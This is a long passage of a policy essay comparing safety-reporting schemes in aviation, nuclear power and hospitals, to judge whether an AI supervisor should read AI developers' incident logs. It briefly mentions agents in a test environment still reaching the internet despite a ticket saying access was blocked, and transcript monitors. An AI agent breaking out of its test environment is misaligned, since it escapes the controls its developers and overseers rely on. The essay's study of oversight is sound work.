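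This is the closest thing in US aviation to a test of access alone, because the FAA had already promised not to punish people and the main change was who read their reports. The test isn't clean, because the tenfold figure comes from congressional hearings at which the scheme's supporters testified, and organisations that had opposed the FAA's version were now urging their members to take part. The FAA ran the 1968–71 scheme throughout and withdrew only the immunity, so the fall in reports there suggests that punishment matters too.

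### What happens to a report

On a dark night in the scheme's early years, a controller near Las Vegas told a pilot he could descend to 3,500 feet, then gave him a new heading. The pilot asked at least three times for the minimum safe altitude before he learned that it was 4,800 feet. He landed safely and reported the incident to NASA.

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how its staff would handle such a report today:

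1. The report arrives online, by post or through an airline's own reporting programme. Two analysts screen it within five working days. If it describes a hazard that someone should fix, they can send an alert, without names, to whoever has authority to fix it.
2. Analysts group reports about the same event and choose some for closer study. They may telephone the reporter to clarify details.
3. They remove everything that could identify the reporter and return the identification strip from the top of the form, which serves as proof that the person filed it.
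4. They add the finished record to a public database and destroy the original.

Eisenbraun explains that NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board. The FAA receives a copy, and the reporter's name stays on the report.

The Las Vegas report was the second of its kind. NASA alerted the FAA, which changed the procedures there without needing to know who the pilots were.

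Reports without names are harder to check. Langhorne Bond, who ran the FAA in the late 1970s, complained that much of NASA's information was nearly a year old and that nobody had verified it. Once NASA has destroyed the original report, nobody can check it. NASA also can't order repairs. In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, and for each alert someone else had to decide whether to act.

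The scheme also depends on the regulator financially, since the FAA provides most of its funding. Wiles reports in *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* that some pilots worried about cuts when the government invited comments on the scheme in 2025, though officials described the exercise as a routine review.

### When the FAA waives a penalty

People who report to NASA have two kinds of protection. The FAA can't use their report to discipline them, unless it concerns a crime or an accident. And if the FAA learns of a violation from someone else, it will still waive the fine or licence suspension when four conditions hold:

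- The violation was inadvertent.
- It didn't involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA hasn't found the person in violation in the previous five years.
- The person sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have become aware of it.

Suppose a pilot strays from her assigned altitude on 1 June and a controller tells the FAA. If she reports to NASA by 11 June and meets the other conditions, the FAA can record a violation but can't fine her or suspend her licence. If she strays again two years later, this protection no longer applies.

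The original rules were more generous, because one timely report protected everyone involved, not just the person who wrote it. In 1979 Bond tried to abolish the waiver and keep only confidentiality. He said that in 1976 and 1977 the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots but had to drop another 116 because of the waiver. He added that at least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have come close to a violation.

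The scheme's defenders replied that they had expected some abuse, that it was rare, and that the value of the information outweighed it. John Burton, the congressman who oversaw the FAA's programme, found that about 28% of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA hadn't asked NASA in time whether a report existed. In another 40%, he found faults in the FAA's equipment or procedures. His findings weaken Bond's claim considerably, but the waiver did protect some violators.

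Bond's proposal wouldn't have let the FAA see any more reports, but the president of the Air Line Pilots Association still warned that nobody would describe an incident in detail only to have the FAA "build a case against him". Whether or not he had misread the proposal, a supervisor that wants candid reports has to consider what staff believe it can see as well as what it can see.

Under the eventual compromise, the waiver covers only the person who files, and only if they have no recent violation. NASA had been receiving more than 5,000 reports a year before then. *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997) gives a later figure of 32,000, and the 2023 total was 106,087. Partial protection was evidently enough to keep the scheme going, although some of the increase may have come from growth in air travel and from multiple reports of the same event, because each person involved now had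 a reason to file.

The dispute also produced a rough check on how much the scheme missed. When the FAA investigated an incident, it asked NASA whether anyone had reported it. In a 1978 sample, about 3,300 of these queries produced 175 matches, so only around one in 20 of the incidents the FAA already knew about had reached NASA. The scheme was young and the FAA's queries may not have been typical, but even thousands of reports can be a small share of all incidents.

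### Airline programmes with an inspector on the committee

Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary reporting programmes that the FAA maintains for people who work in aviation. In an Aviation Safety Action Program, employees report to their own airline, and the regulator has much more direct access to the report than under NASA's scheme.

The airline's programme manager passes each report to a committee made up of an airline representative, a union representative and an FAA inspector. The committee decides whether to accept the report and recommends any correction, such as retraining. If the committee accepts the report, the employee who filed it gets limited immunity from discipline. The airline keeps the documents, so the inspector can read reports knowing which airline they concern, but the FAA doesn't build up a file of them.

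The main criticism of these programmes comes from the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action* (2009). In January 2006 a contract mechanic in El Paso died while looking for an oil leak in an engine that two pilots were running. Within 24 hours the pilots asked to have the accident included in their airline's programme, and the programme's committee accepted it. The FAA's committee member, a former pilot at the airline, first saw the report at the meeting a week after the accident, although the airline and the union had received it immediately. He later told the airline about another FAA inspector's confidential complaint about the case.

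The pilots received letters of warning. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General objected that the programme should never have accepted a report about a fatal accident, and that the FAA hadn't properly defined the "intentional disregard for safety" that is supposed to disqualify a report. Some committee members saw the programme as an amnesty, and the auditors wanted stronger oversight to prevent it from becoming one.

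The committee replied that it had found no intentional disregard. Crash investigators later pointed to the airline's poor training of contract mechanics and the airport's failure to circulate a rule about running engines near the terminal, which fits the committee's view. The FAA defended partnership with airlines as valuable, and the auditors also didn't want to return to relying mainly on fines. NATA, a trade association, warned in *Federal Report Criticizes FAA’s Oversight Of Aviation Safety Action Program* (2009) that the problems could endanger a useful programme if the FAA didn't fix them quickly.

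The auditors have the better argument about accidents. The regulator grants immunity to get information it wouldn't otherwise receive, and investigators were going to look into a death at an airport gate anyway. By the same reasoning, an AI supervisor would have little reason to offer protection for an event like the Hugging Face break-in, which the victim had already announced. It would gain more by protecting reports of near misses that nobody outside the developer could have noticed.

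The audit also showed that a regulator may learn little from a seat on a committee. Inspectors sent FAA headquarters quarterly summaries that typically gave the number of reports but not what they were about. The same problems, such as straying from an assigned altitude, came up quarter after quarter with the same proposed remedies. Confidentiality rules also kept the auditors from getting the airlines' data.

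### When the pilots walked out

These programmes need the unions' consent, and the unions can withdraw it. Flight Safety Foundation (2009) reports that pilots' participation lapsed at American, Comair and US Airways in late 2008, when the agreements came up for renewal. Delta's pilots had already left in 2006.

The quarrels were about discipline by the airlines. American's programme had run for 14 years and served as a model for others, according to NBC DFW, but the pilots' union accused the company of using it to punish captains for inadvertent lapses. Pilots and airlines also disagreed about whether an airline could discipline someone for a reported event it had learned of in another way. Many pilots saw even extra simulator training as punishment.

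Delta's pilots returned to their reporting programme in January 2009. American restored its programme that March, as Flight Safety Foundation's *FSF Praises Reinstatement of American Airlines ASAP* (2009) records, and US Airways had restored its own by May. But in 2010 the mechanics' union at Comair withdrew from its programme, saying it had lost faith that anyone would ever run it by the rules, according to AIN's *Comair Mechanics Pull Out of FAA Safety Program* (2010).

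The pilots left these programmes because they feared their employers. FAA inspectors also took part, but they don't seem to have been a reason for leaving. This is evidence that staff can accept a regulator's involvement, though it comes from unions that had already agreed to the arrangement, and the accounts don't give figures for how many reports the airlines lost. If engineers at an AI developer feel the same way, a rule that limits only what the supervisor may do with a report would not restrict their managers, whom they fear most.

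### Flight data

Airlines also run flight-data programmes, usually called FOQA, in which onboard equipment records every flight. Aviation Week's *And the Grandparent of Safety Reporting Systems* traces them, like the airline reporting programmes, back to NASA's scheme. US rules restrict the FAA's use of the data in enforcement.

The reason for the restriction must be slightly different here, because a pilot can't make the recorder record less. The restriction can protect airlines' willingness to collect and analyse the data, and crews' willingness to tolerate this. An AI agent's transcripts are similar. Even if its staff can't keep an event out of the transcripts, a developer could still store fewer of them or search them less often if it expected every search to lead to a fine.

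Flight data also can't replace reports. The recorder can show that an aircraft came in too fast, but the crew may be the only people who know that they were tired or had misheard the controller.

### Denmark keeps the regulator as the reader

Denmark changed its law in 2001, taking nearly the opposite approach to the US in 1976. In 2000, the head of the Danish air traffic controllers' association had explained on prime-time television that controllers weren't reporting incidents because they feared sanctions, especially when an incident was partly their own fault.

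*Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper that Denmark presented at a conference of ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, describes Denmark's reporting system. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and airports are legally required to report to the aviation authority. The authority may not disclose the reports or use them to prosecute the people who filed them.

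SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) describes the Danish scheme, drawing on an account by Peter Majgård Nørbjerg, head of incident investigation at Naviair. Naviair runs Danish air traffic control. A controller has 72 hours to report. Immunity doesn't cover accidents, sabotage, substance abuse or gross negligence, and anyone who breaches confidentiality can be punished. At Naviair, reports go into a locked compartment that only the safety investigators can open. The investigators may give management a name only in cases of gross negligence, substance abuse or doubts about competence. Naviair can retrain a controller or take her off duty, but not as a punishment.

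Reports to Naviair of losses of separation, in which aircraft come too close to each other, rose from 15 to between 40 and 50 after the reform, according to GAIN Working Group E, an aviation group that promoted just culture. This is a large increase, about threefold. The group also says that total reports rose from 15 in the year before the reform to 980 in the year after it, but these totals don't seem to be comparable. The earlier one seems to have consisted only of losses of separation, while the later one also includes things like departures from procedure and failures of radio equipment.

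According to Denmark's own paper, pilots' flight reports rose by more than 75% after the reform. Pilots had filed these reports before, and the authorities had read them, but pilots had no protection from prosecution and the reports could be released to the press. In 2002 the authority received 3,617 reports of all kinds, about 24% of them about air traffic. Many described situations that could have put one aircraft in another's path on a runway, and the authority and the service providers acted on them.

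The Danish figures show that reporting can rise a great deal even when the regulator reads the reports. They are the best evidence in aviation against the view that such access inevitably deters reporting. They don't show that access is harmless, because there was no comparison group whose reports went to someone else. Immunity, confidentiality, the legal duty to report and an intensive briefing campaign at Naviair were also introduced together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed.

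Mandatory reporting is now the norm in Europe under EU Regulation 376/2014, which covers the reporting, analysis and follow-up of occurrences in civil aviation. According to Aerossurance's *NASA ASRS at 40 and the Continued Challenge of Timeliness*, the US has no comparable mandatory scheme, and NASA's voluntary one fills part of the gap. Britain began mandatory reporting in 1976, the year NASA's scheme opened.

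European aviation law also contains the principle of just culture, but putting it into practice is harder and still requires motivation and skill from organisations, according to the white paper *The Future of Safety Culture in European Air Traffic Management*. A duty to report is easiest to enforce when someone else might reveal a failure to report. A Danish controller knows that the pilot must report the same incident, and the pilot's report won't incriminate the controller as long as the controller files one too. An engineer who is the only witness to a skipped check has less reason to worry about being found out.

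### Reading the totals

Report totals are as ambiguous in aviation as in an AI developer's log, so the working group goes too far when it argues that any increase in reporting is a healthy sign. NASA concedes that nobody can know how many accidents its reporting scheme has prevented.

Reports also come only from people who choose to submit them. NASA cautions that near collisions may look more common in one area simply because pilots there know the scheme better. The resulting biases can't be fully measured, so NASA treats the number of reports about a type of event as the minimum number that occurred. Controllers wrote 44.5% of the reports in the late 1970s but 3% in February 2026, when airline and air-taxi pilots wrote 53%. The controllers' share presumably fell because they now have their own FAA programme and other groups report far more than they used to, rather than because controllers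 became that much more careful.

Changes in how reports arrive also affect the totals. NASA accepts electronic transfers from companies that already collect safety reports, so some of the growth in its intake may be reports that employees had filed elsewhere. Intake fell by 39% in 2020, presumably because the pandemic had grounded so many aircraft.

ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) shows how hard it is to interpret even a small change in the figures. ACSF, a safety foundation for charter airlines, runs a reporting programme with 292 participating members. Monthly reports fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June, and regulatory violations fell from six to none. The foundation suggests that winter weather and holiday traffic may have raised the January figure, operators may have become safer, or fewer people may have been reporting. AIN (2025) leans towards the last explanation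 because the number of reports NASA received stayed high.

Flight data could help show whether a fall in reports reflects fewer mistakes or less reporting. If fewer altitude deviations were reported in June than in January, but flight recorders showed that aircraft had strayed from their assigned altitude just as often, the fall would reflect less reporting.

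## Nuclear inspectors who read the plant's own problem log

US nuclear regulation took nearly the opposite approach to NASA's aviation scheme. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, stations at least two inspectors at every operating power plant. These resident inspectors know which plant they are judging, can read the log where its staff report problems, and work for an agency that can issue fines. Plant staff still file many reports.

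### From condition report to closure

The log is part of the plant's corrective action programme. Federal rules require plants to identify and correct conditions that could affect safety, but staff report much smaller problems too. A worker can file a condition report about a loose label, a missing step in a procedure or a safety pump that won't start. Plants commonly receive several thousand reports a year, and some receive more than 10,000.

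Suppose a technician finds oil under a backup cooling pump and files a report. The NRC's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R)* (2026), the instructions inspectors use to assess these programmes, sets out what should happen next. The control room operators should hear about it promptly so they can judge whether the pump would still work in an emergency. Staff should then rank the problem by its importance to safety, which determines how thoroughly they investigate it.

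A plant may be able to close a report about a worn pump seal by repairing it. But if the fault could have disabled the pump in an accident, the plant may have to find the root cause, act to prevent a recurrence and later check whether the action worked. By comparison, even a retrospective is optional under OpenAI's published incident plan.

The low threshold takes up a lot of staff time. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, has tried to cut the paperwork with *Reduce Cumulative Impact from the Corrective Action Program*.

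### How inspectors use the log

Resident inspectors are supposed to screen every item in the log, according to the NRC's *Plant Status* (2026). They can read the entries on a computer or on paper, or attend the daily meetings where plant staff review them. If one issue needs more than about half an hour, they should switch to a formal inspection.

Inspectors have to do this screening quickly. The NRC budgets 804 hours a year at a two-unit site for all routine monitoring, which covers plant tours and control room visits as well as this screening. If the site files 8,000 reports a year, one minute on each would take 133 hours, about a sixth of the total. Inspectors therefore use the screening to choose which problems to study closely.

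| Review | Frequency | Hours budgeted per site |
|---|---|---|
| Trends across reports | Twice a year | 20 to 24 |
| Selected problems in depth | 7 to 9 a year | 90 to 110 |
| Visiting team | Every three years | 64 to 81 |

During other routine inspections, inspectors also spend 10–15% of their time checking how the plant handles problems in the area being inspected. For the trend reviews, they look beyond the log to repair backlogs, repeated maintenance jobs and lists of faults that operators have learned to work around. Faults that staff have repeatedly chosen to tolerate can be more worrying than new ones.

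The inspectors' tours give them an independent check on the log. If an inspector finds a corroded pipe, she can look up whether staff had already reported it. If staff repeatedly fail to record safety problems they know about, that counts against the plant. The NRC also warns that a department with few reports of its own may have set its threshold for reporting too high, so a short log won't necessarily make a plant look safe.

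### Why staff keep filing

The NRC's enforcement policy gives plants a reason to put violations in the log. The NRC normally records a violation as a "non-cited violation", with no fine, if it has very low safety significance and the plant enters it in its corrective action programme and restores compliance. Deliberate violations don't get this treatment. A plant that hides a minor violation risks losing this leniency. Economists have studied this incentive in formal models of self-reporting.

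That protects the company, but the technician may be more worried about her supervisor. Federal law prohibits nuclear employers from retaliating against workers who raise safety concerns. A worker can complain to the Labor Department, and the NRC can penalise the employer. Plants are also expected to check whether disciplinary decisions might frighten other staff into silence.

Inspectors can test this by interviewing staff and long-term contractors, or by running focus groups. The NRC suggests asking whether workers need a supervisor's approval to file a report, whether they handle some problems informally instead, and whether they have heard of anyone suffering for raising a concern. It also tells inspectors to consider less obvious reasons why people don't report problems. Overworked staff may not want to create more work for themselves, and people may stop reporting if nobody fixed the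 last problem they reported.

Workers can also take allegations directly to the NRC. If the number from a plant jumps to at least twice the industry average, inspectors treat it as a possible sign of fear there. But allegations can rise either because workers have stopped trusting their managers or because they have become more confident in the NRC, and a very frightened workforce might make none. In 2016 the NRC concluded that operators at the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee did not feel free to raise safety concerns without fear of retaliation. They feared their own management, as the pilots did in the disputes with American and Delta.

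### What the records showed at Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse, a reactor in Ohio, is the best-known case in which inspectors had access to warning signs and still missed the danger. The reactor's cooling water contains boric acid. If water seeps through a crack and evaporates, it leaves behind the acid, which can corrode steel.

On 16 February 2002 the plant shut down to refuel and inspect the nozzles that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. Nuclear Engineering International's *Cracked nozzles lead to corrosion* describes how the operator, FirstEnergy, found cracks in three nozzles and reported them to the NRC on 27 February. When workers cleared away the boric acid around one of the nozzles, they found that corrosion had eaten a cavity through the lid's thick steel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold in the reactor's pressure.

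The plant had records of the warning signs. During the refuelling outage in 2000, staff filed condition reports about boric acid on the vessel. Filters in the reactor building had also been clogging with boric acid and rust. A photograph in *Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Plant* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, shows the rust and boric acid that the resident inspector saw on the lid in 2000. The inspectors therefore had a chance to recognise the problem nearly two years before workers found the cavity.

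This happened partly because plant staff and the NRC had reasons to think the deposits weren't urgent. Staff blamed leaks from joints above the lid, which had caused deposits before. According to an NRC brochure, *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, the industry and the NRC had considered in 1993 whether an undetected nozzle leak could badly corrode a reactor's lid. They judged it unlikely because someone would notice the leak first. The evidence of a nozzle leak at Davis-Besse was visible, but people didn't recognise it because they expected a different source.

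An NRC task force concluded that the damage was preventable. According to *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a summary of the case, the task force found that FirstEnergy had given safety problems too little attention and that the NRC had not put together information it already had. The company, the industry and the NRC had also failed to follow up relevant experience from other plants. The resident inspectors did not understand how serious the deposits could be, and they did not fully report what they had seen to colleagues who might have understood.

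FirstEnergy's formal statements to the NRC were less reliable than the condition reports. In August 2001, after cracked nozzles had been found at other reactors, the NRC asked about the condition of the lid, and FirstEnergy responded that autumn. In a 2006 agreement with prosecutors, FirstEnergy accepted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false representations to the NRC in those responses. It paid $28 million. This is a strong argument for letting a supervisor see the log, since the company's letters misled the NRC about a problem that staff had recorded internally.

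The internal records weren't entirely accurate either. One work order gave the impression that staff had cleaned the boric acid off the lid in 2000, but some was still there. An inspector who checked only whether the job was closed would have been misled. The equivalent at an AI developer would be a ticket recording that staff had blocked a test environment's internet access when an agent could still reach the internet. To check that repair, an inspector would have to see someone test the connection.

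Davis-Besse is weak evidence about whether inspectors make staff less candid. Staff recorded the deposits even though inspectors could read the log, but someone may have left out more revealing details. The case is much stronger evidence that a supervisor can have a warning and fail to act on it, as OpenAI did with its agents' message board before the Hugging Face breach.

### Reading more of the log, then cutting inspection time

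After the cavity was found, the NRC required FirstEnergy to get the agency's approval before restarting the reactor, which stayed shut until 2004. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force* records that the task force made 51 recommendations and senior managers endorsed all but two.

The NRC has changed how inspectors read the log since 2001. The procedure in NRC (2001) relied on samples and an annual inspection. In 2003 the NRC strengthened the resident inspectors' routine reviews and added reviews of long-standing problems and of experience at other plants. By 2007 it was telling resident inspectors to screen every item. The current instructions also call for some searches to go back at least five years, particularly for problems that develop slowly, such as boric acid build-up. Someone reading only the latest reports could easily miss such problems.

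In 2026 the NRC cut back its inspections, partly because the industry's safety record had improved. In *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, King (2026), the NRC's most senior staff official, proposed abolishing the team visits that reviewed each plant's corrective action programme every two years. King reported that inspectors had made 972 findings under the problem-handling procedure in ten years, more than under any other procedure. Only 12 were more serious than "Green", the NRC's lowest category, and the visiting teams had found none of them.

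*Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014* objected that this misunderstood the purpose of the visits. The team was there to judge whether the plant could find and fix problems before they became serious, so a lack of serious findings didn't make the visits useless. Crowell also warned that another change would leave some minor failings out of the NRC's inspection reports, so they would appear only in the plant's log. *Commissioner Wright's Comments on SECY-26-0014* argued that relying on resident inspectors would lose the fresh perspective of outsiders.

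Crowell and Wright have the better argument, given what happened at Davis-Besse. An inspector who has seen the same deposits for two years may start to think they are normal. The count of findings also can't show whether plants prepared more carefully because they knew a team was coming.

The commissioners kept the visiting team but cut it from four people to two and had it visit every three years instead of every two, according to Obadina and Siwy's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*. The earlier procedure, the NRC's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R)* (2023), budgeted about 250 hours for each visit, or 125 hours a year. The budget since September 2026 works out at 21 to 27 hours a year. Resident inspectors make up some of the difference, because they must now study at least seven problems a year in depth instead of four.

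### The industry's confidential assessments and the Critical Mass case

Plants also undergo assessments by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American utilities founded in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island. INPO sends teams of experienced staff, including people from other plants, to judge how well a plant is run. It keeps its assessments confidential, partly so that managers and workers will speak openly about weaknesses. Crowell considers this work a useful complement to NRC inspections but not a replacement for them.

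Under an agreement with INPO, NRC inspectors can review INPO's confidential findings and recommendations when a plant enters them in its own corrective action programme. The confidentiality is mainly meant to keep the assessments from the public.

The courts considered the argument that publication would end candour in a case brought by Critical Mass Energy Project, a group critical of nuclear power. INPO voluntarily gave the NRC reports about events at plants, on condition that the agency didn't release them without INPO's consent. In 1984 the group requested the reports under the Freedom of Information Act, which exempts confidential commercial information from disclosure. The NRC refused, arguing that publication would make it harder to obtain such information in future. The group pointed out that the NRC had the power to demand the reports.

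In 1992 the full federal appeals court in Washington ruled 7–4 for the NRC. It held that commercial information given voluntarily to the government is confidential if the provider wouldn't customarily release it to the public. The NRC could therefore keep INPO's reports secret even if it had the power to demand them. The court left an older, stricter test in place for information that companies were forced to provide.

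Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on that court, objected in her dissent that the new test gave too much weight to the provider's own habits. Critics also feared that agencies and companies could agree to call submissions voluntary just to keep them secret. The majority replied that the law doesn't require an agency to use its powers in whatever way makes the most information public.

The Supreme Court changed the law again in 2019. It held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. The distinction between voluntary and compelled submissions therefore matters less than it did in 1992.

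The Critical Mass ruling gives little support to keeping inspectors out, because the NRC already had INPO's reports and the dispute was about whether to publish them. The court also accepted largely as common sense that confidentiality encourages cooperation, without data showing that workers reported less when outsiders could read what they wrote. An AI developer could cite the case to stop a supervisor from publishing its incident log, but it would need a different argument for refusing to show the log to the supervisor.

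### What thousands of reports can prove

Thousands of condition reports a year are good evidence that inspectors' access doesn't stop people from using a log. But a drop in certain kinds of report could be hard to see in the total. Suppose a plant receives 8,000 reports a year, and in 400 of them workers admit their own mistakes, such as skipped checks. If fear of inspectors halved those admissions while workers kept reporting loose labels and oil leaks as before, the total would fall by only 2.5%.

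There is also no comparison group, because every operating American plant has resident inspectors. Comparing reports before and after the NRC expanded its log reviews in 2003 would be a rough test, but reports could have risen because Davis-Besse made staff more alert. To isolate the effect of access, researchers would need to compare similar kinds of reports at plants where inspectors' access changed at different times.

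Nuclear plant managers also have unusually strong reasons to keep a useful log. The NRC can keep a reactor shut, its inspectors can check much of the equipment directly, and plants must have a system for correcting safety problems. INPO gives staff another place to discuss weaknesses without public exposure, which may make it easier to accept the regulator's access to the log. No US supervisor has comparable powers over AI developers. If one gained only the right to read their logs, the nuclear record would be a poor guide to how much staff would keep writing in them.

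## Why staff report or stay silent

Nuclear plants can count the reports their workers file, but not the ones workers decide against filing. Hospitals can estimate how much goes unreported, because doctors and nurses keep a chart on every patient whether or not anyone files an incident report. Researchers who check the charts for harm usually find that staff reported very little of it. Fear seems to explain some of the silence, but perhaps less than one would expect from the dispute over inspectors' access.

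### Just culture and psychological safety

The usual remedy for fear of punishment is a just culture, an idea associated with the psychologist James Reason. In his definition, given in GAIN Working Group E's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), the organisation encourages and even rewards people for providing safety information, but everyone also knows where the line is between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. Reason argues in *Achieving a safe culture* that a safe organisation has to be an informed one, so it needs people to report what they see, and that reporting depends on a just culture.

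Supporters of a clear line between honest mistakes and culpable behaviour argue that if nobody is ever punished, people have little reason to be careful or to report anything. Dekker, in *Just culture*, objects that this guidance treats some behaviour as inherently culpable, when the line is really a judgement. Suppose an engineer starts a test without checking its internet connection, as everyone on her team does when they are busy. Her manager might call that an honest mistake, while an inspector who has just read about a break-in might call it reckless. In the El Paso case, the airline committee and the federal auditors worked from the same phrase, "intentional disregard for safety", and still disagreed. A promise to spare honest mistakes therefore reassures staff only as far as they trust whoever will apply it.

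Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, defines psychological safety as a shared belief "that the team is safe for interpersonal risk taking", so it concerns what the team believes rather than what its employer promises. Members of such a team expect that it won't embarrass, reject or punish someone for speaking up. She distinguishes this from permissiveness, and from cohesion, since a close-knit team may be reluctant to disagree. In her study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company, teams with more psychological safety showed more learning behaviour, such as asking for help and talking about errors.

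Most of the risks she describes come from inside the organization. Someone who admits a mistake may look incompetent to colleagues or make a bad impression on whoever decides promotions. Limiting how inspectors can use the records would not reduce either risk.

### Better-led hospital units with more recorded errors

According to a summary of *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Edmondson's study of drug errors, she expected hospital units with better leadership and relationships to make fewer errors but found that they had higher recorded error rates.

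The study covered eight randomly selected units in two urban teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for drug errors by reading charts, visiting the units daily and collecting confidential written reports. They counted errors that had harmed a patient or could have done so. The units' rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per 1,000 patient days. Edmondson sent a questionnaire about leadership and teamwork to 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists, and 159 replied. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error rates nor the replies, observed each unit and ranked the eight by how openly staff discussed mistakes.

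Error rates were higher in units that did better on almost every measure of a good unit. The correlation was 0.76 with the staff's view of the unit's performance and 0.74 with the quality of relationships, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched perfectly and 0 that they were unrelated. The observer's ranking also closely matched the error rates, except for one unit that was clearly out of place.

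Perhaps the well-led units had sicker patients, who need more drugs and so give staff more chances to go wrong. But the pattern remained when Edmondson allowed for the severity of illness. Her preferred explanation was that staff in the open units were more willing to report. To support it, she split the errors by how the investigators had learned of them:

| Staff rating of the nurse manager | All detected errors | Errors known only from voluntary reports | Errors also found by chart review |
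|---|---|---|---|
| Coaching | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| Setting direction | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.41 |

The strong correlation was in the reports. If the well-led units had simply made more errors, the charts should have shown one about as strong. With only eight units, though, any of these correlations could be far from the true figure, and the ones for chart review are not statistically distinguishable from zero.

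In Edmondson's study of hospital units, a director who ranked the units by recorded error rate would probably have praised some of the most fearful ones. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient felt that her manager had put her "on trial". In the most open, the manager considered a "nonpunitive environment" essential. But Edmondson could only speculate about whether the open units were safer, because, as she acknowledged, she couldn't separate the errors people made from those that someone detected. A supervisor would likewise be wrong to take a long incident log as proof that an AI developer was safe.

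The study also bears on the regulator's role, although Edmondson wasn't testing it. Units in the same hospital answered to the same outside authorities, yet they differed greatly in their openness. In Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*, she says the effect is local to small work groups, typically of four to 20 people, and depends largely on particular doctors and nurse managers. Fear of a regulator could still lower reporting in every unit at once, which a comparison between units wouldn't detect. But much of the variation has nothing to do with who outside the hospital reads the reports. An inspector who interviewed only an AI developer's head of safety, or averaged a survey across the whole firm, could easily miss a single team whose members don't admit mistakes.

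### How much harm hospital reports miss

*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) estimated that hospitals' reporting systems had captured 14% of the harm that care had caused to patients on Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for older people. The report is by the Office of Inspector General of the US Department of Health and Human Services, which audits Medicare and the department's other programmes.

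The auditors randomly sampled 780 patients discharged from hospitals in October 2008. Nurses and medical coders screened the patients' records for signs of harm and passed 420 cases to physicians, who identified 302 harmful events. The auditors then told each hospital which patient had been harmed, when and how, and asked whether its incident system had recorded the event. Hospitals answered for 293 events and could show that they had recorded 40 of them.

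Severity made no clear difference to whether staff reported an event. They had reported only two of the 18 events that caused death or permanent disability. They had reported every fall, which hospitals train people to report, but only one of 17 events involving catheters, which are a common source of infection.

The auditors counted harm from medical care whether or not anyone had made a mistake, so the 86% of events that went unreported could include unavoidable side effects and does not measure concealment. The true capture rate could also be somewhat higher than 14%, because the auditors asked about events two years later and acknowledged that hospitals might have failed to find a report or withheld one because they worried about liability.

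Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, found an even larger gap. They compared three ways of finding harm in 795 patient records from three large hospitals with well-established safety programmes. In the most thorough, nurses and pharmacists searched each chart for "triggers", which are signs of possible harm such as an abnormal test result or the use of an antidote. They then looked for evidence of actual harm, and a physician checked their conclusions. This method found 354 events. Software that searched the hospitals' billing codes found 35, and the hospitals' own voluntary reporting systems found four.

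According to American Medical News (2011), two of the four voluntary reports were about permanent harm and the other two were about longer hospital stays. None were about the deaths that the other methods found.

A separate team at one hospital checked the trigger method by examining everything available on the same patients. The trigger method had identified about 95% of the patients this fuller review found had been harmed, and the voluntary reporting system had identified none. Even the fuller review relied on written records, so Classen and colleagues treat their total as a minimum.

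The two studies didn't count quite the same thing, which may partly explain the gap between 1% and 14%. The auditors accepted entries in specialised systems, such as infection logs, and gave hospitals a description of each event to look up. Differences in patients and hospitals may also matter. Kennerly, Kudyakov and da Graca (2014), who used the trigger method at a large health system in Texas, found that voluntary reports and billing codes together would have revealed less than 5% of events. All of these figures are too low for a hospital to treat its incident log as a fair picture of the harm it causes.

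### The improvement since 2012

The results in HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025) look better by comparison. The report covers patients discharged in October 2018. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, hospitals definitely captured 94 of 266 harm events (35%) and missed 49%. The auditors couldn't tell whether hospitals had captured the other 16%.

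But the newer study counts events found through "other surveillance systems" as well as incident reports. Hospitals most often flagged the 94 events by reviewing records or monitoring patients in real time. Much of the apparent improvement may therefore come from better searching rather than from staff becoming more willing to report. AI developers seem to be adopting similar methods, using monitors that read agents' transcripts and searching old transcripts.

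Hospitals did not always learn from the events they captured. The auditors had enough information to see what happened after 48 of these events. Hospitals had investigated 17 of them and made improvements after 11. When hospitals didn't investigate, they often said that the harm was a known risk of the treatment, or that they already knew the cause and had dealt with it.

The same sample shows how much information disappears before it reaches a regulator. Maxwell (2025), in *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, a memo from HHS OIG to the agency that runs Medicare, found that federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events. They had reported five. They also volunteered seven others to states, accreditation bodies and professional groups. (These totals leave out reports to patient safety organisations, which federal law keeps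 confidential.)

| Source | Events it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Required reports to federal and state authorities | 5 |
| All known external reports | 12 |
| Hospitals' incident and surveillance records | 94 |
| Independent review of patients' charts | 266 |

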